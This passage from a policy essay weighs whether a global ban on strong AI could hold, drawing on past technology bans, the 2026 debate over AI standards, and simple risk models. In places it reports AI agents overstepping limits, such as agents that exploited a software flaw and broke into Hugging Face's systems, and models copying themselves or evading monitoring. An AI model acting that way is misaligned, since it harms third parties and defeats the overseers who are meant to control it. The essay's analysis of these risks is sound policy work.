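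The same ban worked much better elsewhere in Brazil. Farmers in the centre and north mostly kept to conventional soy, and their exports grew sixfold between 1996 and 2004, helped by European and Asian buyers who wanted unmodified beans. Some markets offered 10 percent extra for them. Because obeying the ban was profitable, nobody had to search these farmers' silos to enforce it.

### A treaty without inspectors

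The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, had a veto.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug industry and made some real medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. They produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for weapons, and used gene splicing to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Berg's committee had asked biologists to postpone that kind of experiment.

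In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and its agents confiscated patients' medical records. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected scientists in the West believed the story about the meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and revealed how large the wider programme was, but the cause of the outbreak remained in dispute. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and in 1994 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published evidence that the spores had blown from the plant across the city.

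The programme's scientists protected themselves with precautions such as vaccines and sealed laboratories. Secrecy made the accident worse for people outside the plant, because the doctors treating the first patients did not know the cause of the illness. A legal laboratory can also leak, but its staff have less reason to lie to local doctors about it.

Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact ended its programme in 1969. Inspections might have corrected this mistake, so the Soviet case is a better argument against a treaty without verification than against the inspected halt that Scher and colleagues propose. It still shows that a powerful state can run a very large illegal programme for well over a decade while many thousands of employees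 keep quiet about it.

### Cloning people

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. Dozens of countries then outlawed reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34. No US federal law specifically forbids reproductive cloning, though several states ban it.

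Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, claimed to have produced one. Comparing the baby's DNA with the mother's would have settled the question, but Clonaid never allowed it. If the claim was false, as nearly everyone assumes, there is no violator of a cloning ban whose safeguards can be examined.

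The law is probably only part of the reason nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned macaque monkeys from fetal cells in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. With cells from adults they used 42 surrogates, and the two babies that were born soon died. Someone trying this in secret with people would need many egg donors and surrogate mothers, any of whom could talk. Most of the pregnancies would fail, and couples who can't conceive have easier options. If a pregnancy succeeded, the customer would get a child who resembled an identical twin born decades later.

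A child could have been cloned without detection, since a cloned child would look like any other. But there is no sign of a hidden human cloning industry, even after twenty years of progress in cloning animals.

### Why some bans held

The table compares the five cases. Most of the entries are rough judgements, and the two crop bans share a row.

| Case | Cost of breaking the rule | Who could do it | Demand | Visibility | Outcome |
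|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | low for an equipped laboratory | a small circle of specialists | scientific, barely commercial | high, because scientists wanted to publish | the pause held and led to graded rules |
| Edited babies | perhaps a few thousand dollars an embryo, plus a clinic | many skilled biologists | small but growing | low until someone announces a birth | three known births, then prison |
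| Modified cotton and soy | often less than legal seed | millions of farmers | very high | low without a genetic test | mass violation, then legalisation |
| Soviet biological weapons | very high | a few states | military | low, behind civilian institutes | hidden for well over a decade |
| Human cloning | high, with many failed pregnancies | a few specialised teams | very low | many participants, but an ordinary-looking child | no verified birth |

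Demand explains more of the results than cost does. Cotton farmers gained money every season by breaking the law, and the Soviet army thought it was gaining a weapon. A biologist who obeyed the 1974 pause lost a few months. Many parents who obey the ban on embryo editing can instead test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

How well a ban holds also depends on how many people a violator needs. A farmer needed only a neighbour willing to sell him seed. He Jiankui needed embryologists, doctors and eight couples, and someone trying to clone a human would need even more people. The Soviet government needed tens of thousands, but it could order them to take part.

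The severity of the punishment seems to have mattered less. India's ban failed even though the government ordered whole crops burned, while the 1974 pause succeeded without any penalty. Governments also found it politically difficult to punish large numbers of sympathetic people, even when they could find them. Brazilian inspectors, for example, knew roughly where the illegal soy was.

Five cases can't establish a general law, particularly since people tend to remember cases that support an argument. But these five make it implausible that bans on technology always fail, or that they work whenever governments are serious about them.

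### How far the comparison applies to AI

The motive to develop AI is stronger than it was for any of the five technologies. Companies already earn large sums from AI, as the seed companies did from their crops, and governments also want it for military use, as the Soviet Union wanted its weapons. Judged by demand alone, a ban on strong AI belongs with the cases that failed. The example of Brazil's conventional farmers suggests that making compliance profitable could partly help, for instance by keeping valuable weaker systems legal. But the reward would have to compete with what strong AI seemed to offer.

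Strong AI differs from these cases in its dependence on advanced chips, which only a small number of factories make. Farmers could grow more seed from the seed they had, and He Jiankui could buy his materials from ordinary suppliers. As long as training strong AI takes many thousands of chips, the number of people able to break the ban is closer to the number who could run Biopreparat than to the number who could plant cotton. If falling costs bring the requirement down to a few dozen chips, cotton becomes the better comparison. Which case a ban would come to resemble therefore depends largely on whether the objection's first premise, that the means will become cheap, is true.

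The cases don't test that premise very well, because in most of them the technology became cheap and useful through legal work. Monsanto developed its Bt cotton for a legal market, Brazilian farmers got soy from a neighbouring country that allowed it, and He Jiankui used a tool that university scientists had published. A worldwide ban on developing strong AI would remove the legal supplier. The Soviet programme is the only one of the five cases in which violators did a great deal of new research in secret, and it required the resources of a superpower.

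Once strong AI existed, however, people could copy it even more easily than seed. An acre of cotton takes a season to produce enough seed for 300 more, while a computer can copy a model's weights in minutes or hours. Seizing nearly all the copies would achieve very little, because people could copy the rest again. Enforcement might still be possible, since users would need hardware to run the model, but it could fail for political reasons, as it did in Rio Grande do Sul. If millions of people depended on an illegal model for their income, a parliament might legalise it rather than prosecute them.

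The evidence for the second premise, that secret developers would not be detected in time, is mixed. The seeds and the Soviet weapons support it, while cloning and the 1974 pause do not. Inspectors needed test kits to recognise modified soy, and Western governments learned the size of the Soviet programme only after the director of one of its institutes defected. He Jiankui's work came to light quickly because he wanted scientific fame. But a government or company that built strong AI to gain an advantage over its rivals would have good reason to keep it secret, at least until it used the system for something conspicuous.

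The cases offer almost no evidence on the third premise, unintended emergence. Some of Navbharat's customers may have broken the law unknowingly, and Ullrich did, but in both cases somebody had built the forbidden thing on purpose or nearly so. Bollworm-resistant cotton did not arise by accident when farmers combined several legal varieties.

The missing refuges and He Jiankui's forged certificate support the fourth premise, that a ban destroys standards. People who were already breaking one rule tended to drop others, especially those that protected somebody else. Asilomar and the improvement in gene editing since 2018 count against the premise, since in both cases scientists raised safety standards while the riskiest use was off limits. The violators' poor standards also don't prove that they would have behaved well if development had been legal. He Jiankui had the chance to do approved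 research and chose to forge the approval.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is how much harm a single violation can do. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk. The Sverdlovsk accident killed at least 66 people, but the outbreak ended because anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person. Nobody could recall the illegal cotton, but its worst known effects were gradual, and farmers could respond to resistant bollworms with other varieties or insecticides. Each time, people could recover and change the rules. They might not have been able to after the release of a smallpox weapon, and supporters of an AI ban think they would not be able to after the creation of an uncontrolled superintelligence.

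If they are right, a ban on strong AI has to meet a much higher standard than these bans did. Suppose that over several decades 50 groups try to build it illegally, and that enforcers have a 98 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. Their chance of stopping all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. A 98 percent success rate would be excellent for seed inspection, but here it would mean that at least one group probably succeeds, though perhaps only after many years.

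Timing would matter as much as the success rate. Judged as ordinary law enforcement, He's case went fairly well. The public learned of his work within weeks of the twins' birth, he was in prison about a year later, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. But the girls had already been born with whatever changes he had made to their DNA. If enforcers discovered a secret AI project at the same stage, the system would already be running.

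## What would happen to ethical frameworks and development standards

A ban could do harm even if enforcers caught nearly everyone who broke it. Somebody might still eventually build strong AI, or governments might lift the ban, and people would then depend on what they had learned about building it safely. The objection's fourth premise implies that they would have learned very little, because a ban would end the gradual growth of ethics and standards that goes with legal development.

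An incremental ethical framework is a set of norms that people revise as they use each generation of a technology. A recognised development standard is a written practice that an outsider can audit. For example, "Don't let an AI agent loose on other people's computers" is a norm, while "Disconnect the test network from the internet and record who checked it" is a standard because an auditor can check the record.

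### How standards form

Safety standards usually come from accidents. When people use a technology and something goes wrong, investigators find out why, and engineers or officials write a rule to stop it happening again. Auditors check whether people follow the rule, and the engineers or officials revise it if it turns out to be too weak, too strict or aimed at the wrong thing.

Steam boilers went through the whole sequence. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state soon adopted rules for building boilers, and within about ten years American mechanical engineers had written a national code, which they still revise. They could do this because they had thousands of boilers to study, and because society survived each explosion and could learn from it.

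AI developers began the same sequence in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, published by AI Central, reports that OpenAI had switched off safety systems for a test. It says the agents exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software and spent three days inside Hugging Face's systems. METR and OpenAI published their investigations in August. Within a few days in September, California's governor signed two bills creating a framework for independent AI audits, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and senators began drafting a bill that would give AI developers a duty of care. AI Central attributes all of these steps to the attack.

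The summer's accidents also showed that many existing rules applied too late. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the harm happened during research and testing, before the companies had released the models. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want rules on how companies conduct AI experiments. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, since officials who had only imagined how AI might go wrong could easily have kept regulating releases.

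But people don't always learn the right lesson from an accident. The remedies proposed in September are mostly audits, reports and outside evaluators. AI Central objects that none of them covers how to isolate a test, how to manage flaws in the surrounding software, or when a company may switch off its safety systems. After Brockton, officials wrote rules about boilers. An auditor who visits an AI company needs equivalent rules to check it against, and the remedies don't supply them. AI Central blames this on the companies, which largely wrote the remedies for their own failures and can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals can.

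### AI standards in 2026

Many of the existing standards are voluntary. In their published safety frameworks, the leading companies say which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. A company that writes its own framework can also weaken it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and no longer promised to pause when it had no significant lead over its competitors. In November it delayed training its next model anyway. A company may therefore pause without having promised to, but outsiders can't rely on that.

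In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, California's 2025 law on leading AI developers, alongside the safety policy it already had. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another for real use. He values the risk reports that companies publish, which are often embarrassing to them, but he doubts that anyone could specify a report that a less scrupulous company would find hard to game.

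Independent evaluators are supposed to check whether companies do what they claim. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Zvi thinks both have done useful things but have not given evaluators all the access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

Some of the rules now have legal force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Illinois and California now have audit laws.

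Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body in July. As Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* explains, companies would show it their models up to 30 days before release, and might later have to pass its assessment to sell them in the United States. The industry would provide most of the money and help write the early tests. Hassabis based the proposal on FINRA, which regulates American brokerages. FINRA's member firms paid $958.8 million of its $1.62 billion operating revenue in 2024. Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013, found that it had punished only eighteen investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger.

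If governments banned strong AI now, they would interrupt ethical frameworks and standards that are young, partly voluntary and mostly untested, so less would be lost than the objection assumes. An objector can fairly reply that weak standards might have become good ones after another ten years of accidents and revisions, and that a ban would prevent this.

### Rules with nothing to apply to

The simplest way a ban could stop standards from developing is by removing the systems they would apply to. If no one is allowed to build a superintelligence, there is none to audit, and any testing procedure written for one would be guesswork.

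However, a ban would leave a lot of AI in use. Hospitals, banks and freight companies would still use AI agents and have accidents with them. People would still need rules on isolating tests, reporting incidents and giving evaluators access, and much of what they learned would also apply to stronger systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that already exist, so engineers could keep working out how to contain such agents.

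How much safety research engineers could do under a ban depends on its terms. The MIRI draft leaves existing models alone, but the warning signs in the Sanders-Casar bill include a model getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Companies might have to disable or alter models that do this, and those are the models that could teach engineers the most about containment. A supporter of the bill who cares about standards would want an exception for supervised safety research.

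Some rules would not work on stronger systems. Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, write that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. A monitoring standard that works on 2026 models could therefore fail on much stronger ones, and under a ban nobody would find out until somebody broke the ban or governments lifted it.

The objection also overlooks that ethics covers whether to build something as well as how, so a ban is itself an ethical norm. Medicine has rules for experiments on people and also forbids some experiments, and biologists did not give up on ethics by refusing to clone people. A ban can also be easier to audit than a safety framework. Under the MIRI draft, a seventeenth H100 in an unmonitored room is a violation, while people can argue for months about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Inspectors would have to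 develop standards for counting chips, visiting data centres and deciding when several agents are a single system.

None of those standards would cover what to do after the ban had failed. If a hidden group built strong AI, somebody would need to know how to test it, contain it or shut it down. Governments could pay for research on this while the ban lasted, and would probably have to, since companies would no longer need it for their products.

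### Safety research without new models

Safety researchers could also lose access to the systems they most need to study. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, made this argument in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She regards alignment as a practical problem that researchers solve by trying a method on a real model, seeing how it fails and adjusting it. Before capable language models existed, she argued, alignment researchers had plenty of time but nothing to experiment on, so they reasoned about idealised agents, and she considered most of the results poor. If companies stopped building stronger models, researchers would again have to guess what the next generation would be like.

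The comparison is not exact, because a ban that began today would leave researchers with many capable models. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei, who opposes a ban, called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believed another year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. On his account, researchers would not run out of material soon. But he was talking about a year or two, and the halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades. Belrose's argument gets stronger the longer researchers have only the same old models to study.

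Researchers could still do quite a lot of work with existing models under the MIRI draft. A university team could run an open model, examine its weights to see how it reaches its answers, and retrain it to behave differently. Retraining that uses 10²¹ operations needs no approval and would take about 17 hours on the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep, so the team could try a new method every day. It would need permission for much larger runs and could not study what happens above the draft's upper limit.

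The draft's restrictions on research could be a greater obstacle than its limits on training. Methods that make a model safer often make it more useful too. For instance, training language models on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research, and it helped turn the models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Officials applying the restrictions would therefore have to judge many projects that advance both safety and general ability. They would probably refuse some valuable work, because nobody would blame them for discoveries that were never made.

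A halt also frees staff to work on safety. While Anthropic delayed its next model, it moved dozens of technical staff from improving models' capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and began moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. These are the company's own figures, and its staff expected to resume training within months. Under a ban lasting several decades, companies would earn less, and many of these people might leave the field unless governments paid them to stay.

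Some researchers want to reverse Belrose's order and develop the science of safety first. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He works at the AI Futures Project and would like an international ban until such a science exists. He and Belrose disagree about whether people can learn enough about dangerous models by studying weaker ones. A ban could give them time to do this if it is possible, but otherwise a longer ban would mostly prolong their ignorance.

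### Developers who can't ask for help

A ban stops people who obey laws more often than people who don't. Suppose 100 teams would like to build strong AI, 80 of them careful and 20 careless. If the ban stops 95 percent of the careful teams but only half of the careless ones, 4 careful and 10 careless teams remain, and the share of careless teams rises from 20 percent to 71 percent. The objection that a ban would leave strong AI in "worse hands" describes this real effect, but people who make it often leave out that the number of careless teams has also halved. Whether the world is safer depends partly on what the 80 careful teams would have done for everyone else.

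Even well-intentioned developers would also behave worse in secret than in the open. If a legal company's model copied itself onto a stranger's server, the managers could warn the server's owner, bring in outside investigators and tell the government. If the managers of a secret laboratory did the same, they would be confessing to a serious crime under the Sanders-Casar bill, so they would be tempted to deal with the problem themselves and hope that nobody noticed. They also couldn't hire auditors, and they would have fewer colleagues to point out their mistakes. The farmers who planted illegal cotton without refuges, and He Jiankui with his forged ethics certificate, show how easily people who break one rule break others.

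Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting people who report an accident. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and investigators learn about dangers they would otherwise have missed. An AI law could promise a much shorter sentence to anyone who gave early warning of an escaped system. This would weaken the deterrent a little, because violators would know they could reduce their punishment. The pilots' programme also doesn't protect people who break the rules on purpose, as most secret AI developers would.

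Companies that operate legally hide information too, though for different reasons. Westover worries that if auditors can halt a company's work after finding a dangerous model, the company has a reason not to release its models or test them on tasks where they might misbehave. Outsiders would then know less about what the best models can do. Regulated development therefore also needs to reward people who report problems.

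### When nobody can learn from the accident

Developing standards gradually works only if people survive the accidents they learn from. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, powerful misaligned agents could create persistent networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be terrible, but people would recover and write better rules. If AI accidents start small and grow gradually, Kurzweil's method could work for AI much as it did for boilers.

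Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Earlier accidents would teach people about different, easier problems. A capable system might also behave well until misbehaving could succeed, in which case no smaller accidents would serve as a warning.

Even a small chance of an irreversible accident adds up. If engineers need ten serious accidents to arrive at a good standard, and each has a 5 percent chance of being irreversible, they have only about a 60 percent chance of getting through all ten. These numbers are invented, and engineers would probably lower the risk as they learned. But learning from boiler accidents carried no such risk.

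Regulators would also have less time than they had with boilers. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, the models will make two years' progress at the old pace while regulators spend a year writing a rule. An auditor may then check a company against a rule written for systems it no longer uses. For this reason, some people who want development to remain legal now also want it to be slower.

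### Amodei's five principles

The most detailed proposal for slower development comes from Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risk prevention can keep up, though he expected that "progress will still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a possible law for companies at or near the frontier.

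| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and disclose serious incidents. |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and can block them. |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with employee-like access, as bank supervisors do. |
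| A speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build later ones. |
| Pacing the frontier | Companies can't train or deploy models beyond set levels of ability without matching safety measures. |

Amodei believes that the risk depends heavily on how people build AI, including how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company can lead others to follow it, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a modern form of the fourth premise, because careful developers can set an example only while building AI is legal. But a company sets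 a stronger example if it is ahead, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose a worldwide ban that also binds China, unless China could cheat successfully. Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. He suspects that Amodei would still oppose it, and he finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or would notice in time if it couldn't. The argument about lost benefits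 does apply to a worldwide ban, because keeping existing AI would preserve some of them but not the cures that only a stronger system might find.

### What a waiting period would do

The speed limit is the newest part of the proposal. Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen this wait substantially, and safety work would be exempt. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

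The effect depends on how long the company would otherwise need to build the next model. The table shows how many generations it could build in a year if it could make no progress during the wait. This assumption exaggerates the delay, because its staff and older models would keep working.

| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
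| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

As long as each generation takes about half a year, even the longest of these waits reduces a company's pace by only about a third. The wait matters much more if AI learns to build its successors in weeks. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four generations a year, however fast its models worked. But the rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so four generations could still be enough to reach superintelligence.

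Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference from the proposed 60 to 90 days partly to pressure from investors. The company had gone public earlier that month. It also delayed starting to train its next model from November to January at the earliest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

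In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that six more generations would take Anthropic to where it could no longer stop its own AI. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the disaster by 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. His estimate leaves out the safety work people could do during the waits, but 84 days of it would hardly change his conclusion.

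Andrew Yoon, who leads research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks even the longer wait is too short. Common Dreams quotes him saying that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Westover would prefer a six-month wait, or a rule that companies can't use any model made after January 2026 for AI research. Either would slow companies much more than Amodei's proposal, while leaving development legal until governments could agree on a ban.

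Westover also objects to stopping only when a model looks dangerous. Under what he calls safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe, and must halt if it can't. Because the science of assessing such risks is not yet mature, he expects the auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy commercial pressure, so that dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval". Auditors who look only at the finished model would also miss the risk that somebody steals the methods for building it. He agrees with opponents of a ban that such a system might halt American companies for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

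### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of ability, and the limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved.

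Altman and Brockman propose to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. They call it their closest approximation of "model IQ". If a model gave the words that actually came next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁p₂…pₙ)^(−1/n), and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gave three words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

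Perplexity would be hard to turn into an auditable standard, despite the appeal of a numerical measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A limit on perplexity also wouldn't cover most of the gains from giving an old model better tools or more time to compute.

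For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want companies to show that people can still monitor their models. This is sensible, because people need monitoring to discover most other problems. But Altman and Brockman don't say what should happen to a company that fails the test or passes a threshold without taking it, or what role the government should have.

Altman and Brockman's proposal resembles the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* in that both would forbid some level of ability until somebody has shown that it is safe. But Altman and Brockman would let companies proceed one threshold at a time, based on safety judgements that they admit will involve discretion. They do write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, and that they would rather never build it than surrender human control. That commitment would be a conditional ban if somebody had the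 job of judging whether it was kept and there were a penalty for breaking it.

### Who would enforce the standards

Casar replied to Amodei on the evening of 30 November, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He repeated that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. Amodei had also asked for a law, arguing that voluntary measures can't ensure that every company complies. Amodei and Casar agree that the present standards are too weak, but disagree about whether auditors could ever make superintelligence acceptable.

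Others suspect that the companies want regulation for their own benefit. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. UA.News also reports a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok. He thinks capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and mostly distrust the industry.

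Critics can point to more definite evidence in Anthropic's record. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, praised Amodei's second essay but told readers to judge the company by its actions. According to Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. One of the company's lobbyists later promised to revise it. In the November essay, as quoted by Zvi, Amodei wrote that federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with them shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would still keep opposing strong laws. He said an easy way to prove him wrong would be for somebody to write the bill Amodei describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports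 it.

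## An imperfect ban compared with regulated development

According to the objection, strong AI would arrive despite a ban, in worse hands and with less preparation than if development had stayed legal. Even if all the objection's premises are true, a ban could be the safer policy, because some people would also break the rules of regulated development, and a legal company could cause a disaster while obeying them. The two policies should be compared by their total risk.

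### A simple model

Let r be the risk of catastrophe under regulated development, including the risk from people who ignore the regulations. Let q be the chance that somebody builds strong AI in secret during a ban, and s the risk of catastrophe if they do. If nobody does, the ban holds until people build strong AI openly and with better preparation, at a risk of r′. The ban is safer when

q·s + (1 − q)·r′ < r

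Suppose r is 10 percent, s is 30 percent and r′ is 5 percent. The break-even value of q is (r − r′)/(s − r′), or 20 percent. So even though secret development is three times as dangerous as legal development, the ban is safer if it has more than an 80 percent chance of holding.

If secret developers have a 1 percent chance of success each year, q is about 18 percent over 20 years. The total risk under the ban is then 9.5 percent, slightly lower than under regulated development. If the annual chance is 5 percent, q is about 64 percent and the ban's total risk is 21 percent, twice that of regulated development. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

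The answer also depends on the safety gain. If people learned nothing useful during the ban, r′ would equal r, and any chance of secret success would make the ban worse, provided secret developers were more dangerous than legal ones. If they were no more dangerous, a ban with any safety gain would be better unless it was certain to fail. The objection therefore depends on its claim about standards.

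A longer ban allows more safety research but also gives secret developers more time. The table is based on three assumptions: the risk of open development starts at 10 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, s stays at 30 percent, and secret developers have a 1 percent chance of success each year.

| Length of ban | q | r′ | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 years | 5% | 7.7% | 8.8% |
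| 15 years | 14% | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| 30 years | 26% | 2.1% | 9.4% |
| 40 years | 33% | 1.3% | 10.8% |

On these assumptions, the best ban lasts about 15 years, and a 40-year ban is worse than none. If the yearly chance of secret success were 5 percent, a ban of any length would increase the risk. The calculation may slightly overstate the risk of long bans, because secret developers could read published safety research, which might lower s as well.

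The model is also too favorable to bans because it keeps the yearly chance of secret development constant, while falling costs would make such development easier every year. A yearly chance that starts at 1 percent and grows by a tenth each year adds up to 44 percent over 20 years, compared with 18 percent if it stays constant. The model also leaves out the benefits that people give up by waiting and the risk of war. When the ban's advantage is only half a percentage point, as in the first example, a 0.5 percent chance that enforcement leads to an equally terrible war would cancel that advantage.

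### Where people disagree

The next table shows how much the break-even point depends on a person's other beliefs. The numbers are invented to represent three kinds of view.

| View | r | s | r′ | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal companies will almost certainly lose control | 90% | 95% | 40% | 91% |
| The first example | 10% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Legal development is fairly safe, and a ban would teach people little | 5% | 40% | 4% | 3% |

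Yudkowsky and Soares hold something like the first view. On these numbers, they should want a ban even if it had only a one in ten chance of holding. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. In the model's terms, he thinks pacing would leave r about as high as before.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good reason to look for an alternative, but it doesn't show that a ban would be safer, because a ban that might fail has its own risk.

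Supporters and opponents of a ban can have similar estimates of r. Hinton, who signed the call for a prohibition, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Amodei opposes a ban, and Scher and colleagues quote him as predicting a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. The two estimates cover slightly different disasters, but they are close enough that the disagreement must come mostly from other questions, such as whether a ban could hold and whether careful companies can make AI safe.

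Kurzweil and More put q and s high, because they expected secret work to continue and dangerous people to do it. Other critics mainly dispute r. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, dismisses runaway AI as science fiction and prefers government standards and testing. It adds that advanced AI could protect people from other disasters, for example by designing vaccines against new viruses. If so, a ban would leave people exposed to those disasters for longer. But the reply doesn't estimate how much protection people would lose, and most of the proposed bans would still allow specialised systems for designing vaccines.

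Some people prefer a conditional pause. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, asks governments in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to halt the work until there is scientific consensus that it can proceed safely. Hunt reports that Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. The advantage is that the pause ends once r′ is low enough, so people don't needlessly keep running the yearly risk of secret development. If nobody could meet the conditions, the pause would last as long as a ban.

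### Racing between developers

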